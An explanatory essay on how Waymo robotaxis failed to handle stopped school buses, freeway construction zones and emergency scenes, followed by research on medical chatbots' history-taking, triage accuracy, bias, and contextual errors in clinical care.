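On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped, then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left in front of the bus, and drove down the road past its entire left side. It passed the bus's crossing arm, close to the children getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

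Waymo said in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the failure began with detection. But a stopped school bus with children climbing out is itself a cue, whether or not the lights are visible.

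NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that others had already done something similar.

Austin's school district has cameras on all of its buses, and by 20 November it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter in which the district said that, in one of these, the car drove on "while the student was still in the road." The district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. The cars that halted had detected something that required a stop, but they went on after a brief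 halt, as a driver would at a stop sign, instead of waiting as long as a school bus requires.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was holding up the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

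By this account, the car recognized the bus and began to follow the right rule. It then misread the bus driver's intent and put a courtesy ahead of a law. A bus driver with the stop arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so another driver who knew why the bus had stopped would hardly worry about blocking it.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

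The stated cause may not explain every case. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Any violations before the release must have had another cause, and the recall report doesn't include one.

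The violations continued after the update. Austin's schools recorded their 20th by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road when children were boarding and leaving buses. In early December, the district lent the company seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for four hours of testing.

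FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from 19 December, in which the car appears to slow down without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. On 12 January, a car stopped but set off again after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active, the NTSB found in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Neither car appears to have waited correctly and then moved to get out of the bus's way.

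Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds. About 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. A ticket usually changes one person's driving, whereas Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault can recur all over the city until the engineers find it. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, though, because its fleet has one owner and meets far more buses than a family car does.

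On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency has yet to determine what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

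Both statements can be true. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and the fix was complete by mid-November, so the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. A much lower rate of violations could still produce a larger total over the longer period since. But the count shows that the fix didn't end the problem. Waymo's reply also has gaps, because the months since March include the summer holidays and citations depend on someone recording the pass. Still, eight months without a citation is a much better record than the weeks after the November update.

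A rate would be more informative than either figure. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to calculate the rate.

### Freeway construction and a traffic break

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director there, said at the time that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, and that Waymo had studied these cases and made sure its system could handle them all (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

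In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

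Waymo suspended freeway driving again and in June recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognize the zone has missed the cones or what they mean, while one that recognizes it but drives in to avoid something else has ranked the two dangers wrongly. The report attributes the Phoenix events to missed signs, but it doesn't specify which cause or causes applied in the Bay Area or name the other hazards.

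The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car. It began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold everyone behind them, usually so that someone can clear a hazard ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down.

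California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones despite corrections made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also stopped freeway rides in every other market, and that it said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

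The technical causes of the November incidents aren't public. On I-280, the car may have failed to understand the cue and treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, which a driver may overtake, but this is only a guess from the footage. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. None of the accounts mentions construction at the traffic break, so the improvement may not have applied there.

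### Emergency scenes

Unlike a school bus, which has a standard set of signals, an emergency scene may have an ambulance, a few officers, some tape and a crowd in any arrangement. The right response may be something that is normally forbidden.

During a deadly shooting on Austin's West Sixth Street, a bystander filmed a Waymo blocking an ambulance. The car inched forward but didn't clear the way. An officer seemed to talk to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it off. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room and that the officer had helped. Robert Luckritz, chief of the county's emergency medical service, said his crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and added, "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes." Both statements appear in *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*.

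If Waymo is right about the U-turn, the software had detected the ambulance and determined that the car should move. The problem was that a U-turn in a crowded street takes time and blocks the road in the meantime. A human driver might have mounted the kerb or squeezed up against a parked car instead. Waymo didn't say in its statement whether the software considered those options, or whether an ordinary rule against driving on the pavement excluded them.

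Luckritz is well placed to judge the effect on patients, and no evidence contradicts him. But he was judging one incident in which help had already arrived, and he had still raised his concerns with Waymo. The same car could have done more harm if it had been in front of the first ambulance.

In other cases, Waymos have driven into emergency scenes. In late 2025, one drove through a police standoff in downtown Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. It is unclear from the report whether the car failed to detect the officers or failed to work out what they were doing. Any human driver would take drawn guns as a warning to stay away, though no traffic code lists them as a signal. Disruptions without an obvious signal cause trouble too. Robotaxis shut down during a San Francisco power cut, according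 to CBS News.

### Rare cases or missing understanding

Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta manoeuvre an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different." An edge case is a situation unusual enough for ordinary development to miss. If these failures are only edge cases, engineers can find them one at a time, add each to the training data and the tests, and expect fewer surprises as the cars drive more miles.

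Some of the record supports this. Waymo recalled software because its cars had hit chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers only versions older than a November 2024 release, which suggests that Waymo had dealt with the fault in newer ones. By Waymo's account, an update introduced the school-bus fault. Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

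Scenes that change the ordinary rules of the road are routine. School buses stop on the same streets every school day, and road crews regularly close freeway lanes. Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The failures are a small share of those encounters.

Alternatively, the software may lack a general understanding of why the exceptions exist. The school-bus and freeway recalls both describe faults in which a sensible aim took priority over a more important one. Cars left a stopped bus to avoid blocking it, and may have entered construction zones to avoid other hazards. Someone who knows that the bus has stopped so that children can cross, and that cones protect people working in the road, can usually rank those aims correctly in an unfamiliar scene.

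If the failures are separate cases, a repair should hold for the case it addressed, and later failures should be of new kinds. If the software lacks understanding, the old failure should come back whenever the details change. The freeway record looks more like a lack of understanding. Waymo made changes after its cars missed the signs in Phoenix, but a month later its cars were driving between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo then rewrote the software, and in November three cars entered another closure.

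The school-bus record is less clear. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the November fix, sometimes in ways that the recall's explanation doesn't fit, which suggests that Waymo had fixed one cause of the failure but not others. If the absence of citations since March reflects how the cars now drive, though, later fixes eventually dealt with most of the remaining causes. Adding cases one by one is supposed to work this way, although it took longer than Waymo had expected.

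The difference may come from how much the cue varies. A chain across a driveway is an obstacle whatever else is going on, so a car that can see it has mostly solved the problem. School buses vary more, but the law fixes what their signals mean. Construction zones and police operations can be arranged in so many different ways that a list of examples is least likely to be enough for them.

Behaviour alone can't prove a lack of understanding. The thousands of drivers ticketed in Austin presumably know why school buses stop, and they passed anyway through impatience or inattention. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggests that Waymo's cars may have begun to behave similarly as the company made them more assertive. A feature that moves a car along to keep it from blocking others is consistent with that explanation. But the recall report attributes the problem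 to a faulty prediction and doesn't mention assertiveness, so the link is plausible but unproven.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated driving, told Baron that Waymo's safety statistics don't necessarily predict its future safety, because the company changes the software so often. By Waymo's account, for example, the school-bus fault arose because a change to how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour made them worse at waiting for a bus. A repair therefore has to keep working in later releases as well as pass its own tests.

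Vision-language models might help with the understanding step. Their training data includes roadworks, school buses and police cordons in many forms, along with descriptions of what they are for, so a model could plausibly recognize a standoff without an engineer having listed drawn guns as a cue. Waymo described such a component in 2025, before the freeway incursions of 2026. Neither recall report mentions it, so outsiders can't tell whether it misread these scenes, read them correctly but too late, or had no influence on what the car did.

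The component would also have to keep its interpretation consistent from one moment to the next, which Uber's software failed to do with Herzberg, and the planner would have to give that interpretation enough weight. Recognizing the school bus would not have been enough to prevent the failures Waymo described in its recall. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, but they drove on because the software treated them as blocking it.

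## Drawing out what a patient has not said

A car with good cameras can detect the signals on a stopped school bus. In medicine, the right answer often depends on a fact the patient hasn't mentioned, so the clinician has to ask for it.

Clinicians call this taking a history. They start with the chief complaint, the problem that made the person seek help, and usually let the person describe it in their own words. Then they ask when it began and how suddenly, what it feels like, whether it is getting worse, what relieves it and what other symptoms came with it. They also ask about symptoms the person may not have, because the absence of fever or numbness can make a dangerous cause less likely. Next they ask about past illnesses and operations, medicines and allergies, illnesses in the family, and exposures such as smoking or travel. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a project that trains a language model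 to diagnose, gives its model much the same list.

Each answer a patient gives affects which question is worth asking next, so taking a history involves more than working through a questionnaire. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP describes the Calgary–Cambridge model, which medical schools have taught for decades. The model covers building rapport, careful questioning, finding out what the patient is worried about and expects, explaining the findings, and agreeing on a plan.

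People leave things out of a first message mainly because they don't know what matters. They may also write less when they think a machine will read it. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed a chatbot would. The reports written for the chatbot were about a tenth shorter and were less useful for judging urgency. The researchers think one reason is that people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular about them.

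Medical examinations hide this problem because, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out, their questions usually supply the history and test results.

Suppose a woman types, "My left calf has been sore since Saturday. Which stretches would help?" Most sore calves are strained muscles, so a chatbot could reasonably suggest rest and gentle stretches. Its disposition, meaning the level of care it advises, would be self-care. But suppose it first asks whether she has had an operation, a long journey or a spell in bed in the past few weeks. She replies that she had a hernia repaired twelve days ago, which she hadn't mentioned because she couldn't see what a hernia had to do with her leg. Surgery and bed rest both raise the risk of a blood clot, so she needs someone to examine the leg today. If she had answered that she took up running again on Friday, the stretches would have been fine.

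### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how this works with real people comes from a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 UK adults, in groups that roughly matched the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient.

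Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. Every scenario included lifestyle details and medical history unrelated to the problem, so participants had to decide what was relevant.

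The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Participants then said what healthcare service they needed and which conditions had led them to that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

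They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

The results for disposition were less dramatic. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been correct 20% of the time. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

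Disposition arguably matters more to the patient than diagnosis, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind can still get the right treatment. The chatbots did not improve disposition or make it detectably worse. Better history-taking would have solved only part of the problem, since the models themselves chose the wrong disposition in more than four cases out of ten even when given the whole scenario.

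### Where the information was lost

Part of the gap arose before the models had made any useful suggestion. The table shows the share of cases in which each model, and then its users, named a relevant condition.

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | During the conversation | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
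| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Bean and colleagues note that one person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details were in the scenario the person had just read, and any of them might have pointed to gallstones.

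In two of the conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage, users told GPT-4o about a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that one user wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

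Only one of the users said that the pain came on suddenly, and sudden onset is one of the main things that distinguish this kind of bleed from a migraine. The two messages that received opposite advice were therefore less alike than Bean and colleagues suggest. A doctor who heard the other user's message would have asked how quickly the headache started. GPT-4o's advice to that user was still poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign in its own right.

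Models also mishandled information that users did provide. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one user an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users narrowed the conversation themselves by asking yes-or-no questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

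More information was lost between the model and the user than in the other direction. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as users included one in their answers. But the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Someone with no medical training has little basis for choosing between two or three possible explanations, and a question from the model that ruled one out would have helped more than another suggestion.

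The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Ethan Goh of Stanford University says in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently than about their own health. A patient with gallstones can feel where it hurts and has a stronger reason to say so than a participant paid £2.25. But the participants had the relevant facts in writing, some of which a real patient might not have noticed.

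### Examination scores and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on medical licensing questions would have predicted these results. They used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used question set. The models mostly passed, but a model's score on a condition poorly predicted how well people did when they used it for that condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

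The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users played by GPT-4o. They told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use simple language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. The simulated users did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right disposition in 57.3%.

The simulated users were also far too uniform. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten users chose the right disposition or none did. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot varied much more.

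An optimistic bias would matter less if the simulation still predicted which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers tested this by plotting real users' scores against simulated users' scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell by the same amount. For disposition, the slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For relevant conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios real users would find hard. The margins of error are wide because each model had only ten scenarios, but even the top of each range is well below 1.

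A likely reason is that a language model told to play a layperson still has its medical knowledge, and this affects which details it passes on. A newer simulator might imitate confused or forgetful patients better, but testers would have to compare it with real people to find out.

### Newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA Lifestyle that the company had retired the version in the study and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. The GP who helped run the trial replies in Business Standard that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. OpenAI based its claim on internal data about the models' mistakes, which doesn't show how well people do when they use the models.

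No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial using 2025 or 2026 models and members of the public. The closest is a registered trial, listed on the website Syfrah, that compares laypeople using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine.

Most tests of recent models don't require them to draw out what a patient has not said. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others messages in a patient's style, but those messages had to include every clinical fact. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also used prepared cases.

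*ELICITED* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring how many of the facts in a patient's case a model has obtained after each round of questions. After ten rounds, the models had obtained between 58.1% and 68.0% of them. They differed little at first, when they were all collecting the obvious information, then diverged depending on whether they kept finding new topics. Models that mixed targeted and open-ended questions tended to obtain more facts, although the comparison can't prove that the mix was the cause. Knowing more medicine evidently doesn't make a model a better interviewer, since GPT-5.6 was not among the top three, while MedGemma-1.5-4B, a very small medical model from Google, came close to first.

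Getting the facts helps only if the model then uses them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on cases that unfold in stages, and found that the models stick to their first impression from the chief complaint and give too little weight to later evidence. In the calf example, such a model might ask about operations, be told about the hernia and still recommend the stretches.

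Tests like these also depend on how the patient is simulated. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the simulated patient has a fixed list of questions and answers and replies "Not sure" to anything that isn't on it. This stops the patient from volunteering the key fact, but a model gets no credit for asking a good question the testers missed. Trials with actual patients have begun, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes one that had no comparison group.

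### Typos, slang and dramatic wording

The style of a patient's first message shouldn't affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether it does. They started with 61 messages written by GPT-4 as if from cancer patients, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each one in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, made the wording more hesitant or more colourful, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They had already excluded conditions for which gender matters.

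Four models answered the original and altered messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is specialized for medicine. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have something like a lab test. A model's answers vary somewhat even when the message stays the same, so the researchers counted only the change beyond that variation.

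MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the alterations raised advice to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. The detailed results show a somewhat smaller increase. On average, advice about managing at home changed in an extra 7.3% of cases, but this includes changes in both directions. Models switched to recommending home care in an extra 4.6% of cases, and in about 4.1% clinicians judged the switch wrong. Colourful language, with slang and dramatic expressions, had the largest effect, at 12.9% for changes of any kind and 5.9% for wrong switches to home care. Typos changed the advice about as often as the average alteration did, but their overall shift toward home care was under one percentage point and not statistically significant.

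Even 4% is a lot for something that should have no effect, and it may not show up in an overall accuracy score. Gourabathina and colleagues found that total accuracy on these messages hardly changed, because errors in one direction offset improvements in the other. The two don't cancel out for patients, since an unnecessary appointment usually does far less harm than a missed emergency.

After most of the alterations, models were more likely to wrongly tell women than men that they didn't need to see a clinician. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. MIT News gives this figure without mentioning the extra spaces. The researchers also removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. Similar gaps appeared between the patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men, so deleting the word "female" from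 a record wouldn't solve the problem.

One weakness of the study is that a small version of Llama 3 both wrote the hesitant and colourful messages and classified the answers. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a rewrite can change the emphasis without changing any fact. "I'm probably overreacting, but my chest hurts" contains the same symptom as "my chest hurts", but a doctor might hear the two a little differently. The group's follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), therefore compares models with clinicians on reworded cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the research, told MIT News that the models are fragile to changes that human clinicians cope with.

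More recent models still have this problem. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models answer multiple-choice medical questions less accurately when patients describe the case in their own voice. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini gave different diagnoses and levels of urgency depending on the patient's gender. It tested only one set of symptoms, a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea, so it can't show how common such differences are.

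Follow-up questions could reduce the effect of style. A clinician who hears "my head is killing me" asks when the pain started and whether the person has ever had one like it, and can then rely on facts rather than tone. But in a separate test with simulated conversations, Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos and the other formatting changes reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points even when the model could ask questions.

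### Teaching a model to ask

Ordinary chatbots seldom ask questions before they answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in 90% of its first replies to people's health queries. This is plausibly because developers train models on ratings of single replies, and raters tend to score a long, complete-looking answer higher than a question.

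The simplest fix is to instruct the model. *TrustMed-RL* tells it to cover the parts of a history roughly in order, ask about one topic at a time and never repeat a question. The model is also told to treat "I don't know" as unknown instead of as a no, since a patient who doesn't know whether they have lost weight hasn't ruled it out.

Another approach is to have flowcharts choose the questions instead of the model. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The model selects a chart, rephrases its questions conversationally and interprets the replies, while the chart determines what comes next. In simulated conversations, the system followed the charts correctly 99.1% of the time. It was less reliable at finding the right chart, which was among its top three choices in 95.3% of cases.

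*ALLMTS* (2026) does something similar with the guidelines that nurses use on telephone advice lines. The model works through the guideline's questions, and the first "yes" determines the recommended level of care. This raised accuracy to 95%, from 47% when the researchers simply asked a model what the caller should do. Most of the gain seems to have come from sending fewer people to a higher level of care than they needed. However, the system reads a nurse's intake note and doesn't talk to the caller, so it relies on the nurse to have drawn out the facts.

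Developers can also train a model to choose its own questions. *Note2Chat* (2026) treats an interview as a series of decisions under incomplete information. At each step, the model either asks another question or commits to a diagnosis. The researchers built simulated patients from hospital discharge notes, removed the test results and anything else a doctor wouldn't have known at the start, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the resulting conversations. Discharge notes are a practical source of training data because hospitals have far more of them than recordings of good interviews. But the method has the same problem as other training with simulated users, since a model can become good at interviewing patients who are more orderly than real ones.

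Sayres and colleagues at Google tested a trained model with real people who had questions about their own health. They adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash into a "Wayfinding AI" using instructions and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the main study, 130 people used both this version and the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a question in about 96% of its first replies. Participants rated it more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation.

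The study didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate or whether anyone made a better decision. The Wayfinding AI also had a different screen layout, with the questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so some of its advantage may have come from the layout.

### When to stop asking

Asking more questions makes conversations longer. When people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, they exchanged an average of 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary version. They didn't seem to mind the extra length much, and had no clear preference between the two versions on ease of use, efficiency, or which one they would use next time. In an earlier study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered.

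People also ignore questions they don't recognize as questions. In another of the early studies, the AI gave long answers with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Asking several things at once saves turns, and the instructions in *TrustMed-RL* allow two to four related items in one question. But Sayres and colleagues cite research showing that laypeople find double-barrelled questions harder to answer.

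Asking questions can even make a model's answers worse. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models performed worse when researchers told them to ask clarifying questions, and others in which models did worse when they received the facts over several turns instead of all at once. These results fit the finding that models keep focusing on the chief complaint, and the two Oxford conversations in which a model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after receiving extra details.

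In principle, a question is worth asking when p × B is greater than c, where p is the chance that the answer will change the disposition, B is the benefit of getting the disposition right, and c is the burden of asking, including the chance that the person gives up. Suppose that one in 50 people who send the message about the sore calf would reveal a serious risk of a clot, and that missing it would be 1,000 times as bad as answering one more question. Then p × B is 20 times c, and the chatbot should ask. After a few reassuring answers, p will be low enough that the chatbot should stop asking.

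This rule is stricter than requiring a model to cover every part of the history. A hospital doctor may need the family history to plan treatment, but a chatbot deciding between self-care and a same-day appointment often doesn't. In an emergency, the rule can mean asking nothing at first. If someone writes that they have crushing chest pain and can't catch their breath, no answer about their medicines would make an ambulance unnecessary, so the chatbot should tell them to call one and ask its questions afterwards.

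## Fitting medical advice to a person's circumstances

When someone's asthma gets worse, a doctor will usually increase the medication. That won't help a man who uses his inhaler every other day because he has lost his job and can't afford more. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleague Alan Schwartz coined the term "contextual error" for plans like this, which overlook something in the patient's life.

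*Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) defines a patient's context as whatever lies "outside of the boundaries of their skin" and may matter to their care. It divides context into ten domains: access to care, social support, competing responsibilities, relationships with health workers, skills and abilities, emotional state, money, cultural beliefs, spiritual beliefs, and attitude to illness. One disease can also be part of the context of another. If a woman's diabetes is out of control because dementia makes her forget her tablets, a stronger prescription doesn't address the cause.

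A patient's circumstances are different from their preferences, although many of the specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* struggled to separate the two. A patient will probably mention a preference, such as disliking injections, but may not realize that a circumstance, such as no longer being able to read the marks on a syringe, explains their blood sugar levels.

Weiner (2021) breaks the doctor's task into four steps. The doctor notices a clue, or "contextual red flag", such as a missed appointment or a remark about losing a job. The doctor then asks about it, finds out whether a circumstance in the patient's life explains the problem, and changes the plan to fit.

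### Actors in the clinic

In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) sent actors to see 111 internal-medicine doctors between 2007 and 2009 to measure how often the doctors fitted their advice to a patient's circumstances. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. The actors worked from four scripted cases. Each case had a straightforward version, a version with a medical complication, a version with a complication in the patient's life, and a version with both.

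In the asthma case, the actor remarked, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." If the doctor asked about this, his answer depended on the version of the case. Weiner explains in UIC's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care* that in the straightforward version, he reassured the doctor that he was on his wife's insurance, so increasing the medication was correct. In the contextual version, he said that he couldn't afford his medicine and was stretching it out. The Hospitalist adds that his wife's plan didn't cover medicines and that he was using an expensive brand-name inhaler although cheaper generics were available. The doctor had to prescribe a generic or refer him to a scheme that helps with drug costs.

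If a doctor had said "I'm sorry to hear that" and increased the dose for both men, the response would have been right only for the first, and the doctor would not have known that the two men were different.

| Version of the case | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Straightforward | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Complication in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 63% of the medical clues and 51% of the contextual ones. Asking was usually necessary but often not enough, since some doctors learned about the problem but didn't change the plan. Longer visits didn't produce better plans in the contextual cases, so lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result.

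If each complication reduced the success rate independently, about 11% of plans would have been right when both were present. The actual figure was close to that, which is a rough sign that skill with medical complications doesn't make a doctor much better at handling complications in a patient's circumstances.

Every visit in the experiment gave the doctor an opportunity to make a mistake, so these figures don't measure how often doctors make contextual errors in ordinary practice. In an article for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Weiner puts the rate at about 15% of medical encounters. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (2021) cites an analysis of 400 visits by actors, in which doctors who overlooked contextual clues ordered more unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 per visit.

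Weiner and Schwartz's 2013 study looked at whether adapting care to patients' circumstances affects what happens to real patients. Patients at two clinics for US military veterans carried hidden recorders into appointments with trainee doctors, who had consented to this. The researchers identified 208 circumstances affecting patients' care, and the doctors adapted the plan to 123 of them. The researchers then followed the patients' records for up to nine months. Among cases with outcome data, the original problem improved in 71% of those where the plan took account of the circumstance and 46% of those where it didn't.

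The people who judged the outcomes didn't know how the doctor had performed. But nobody assigned patients to better or worse plans at random, and doctors may have been more likely to address the circumstances that were easiest to fix.

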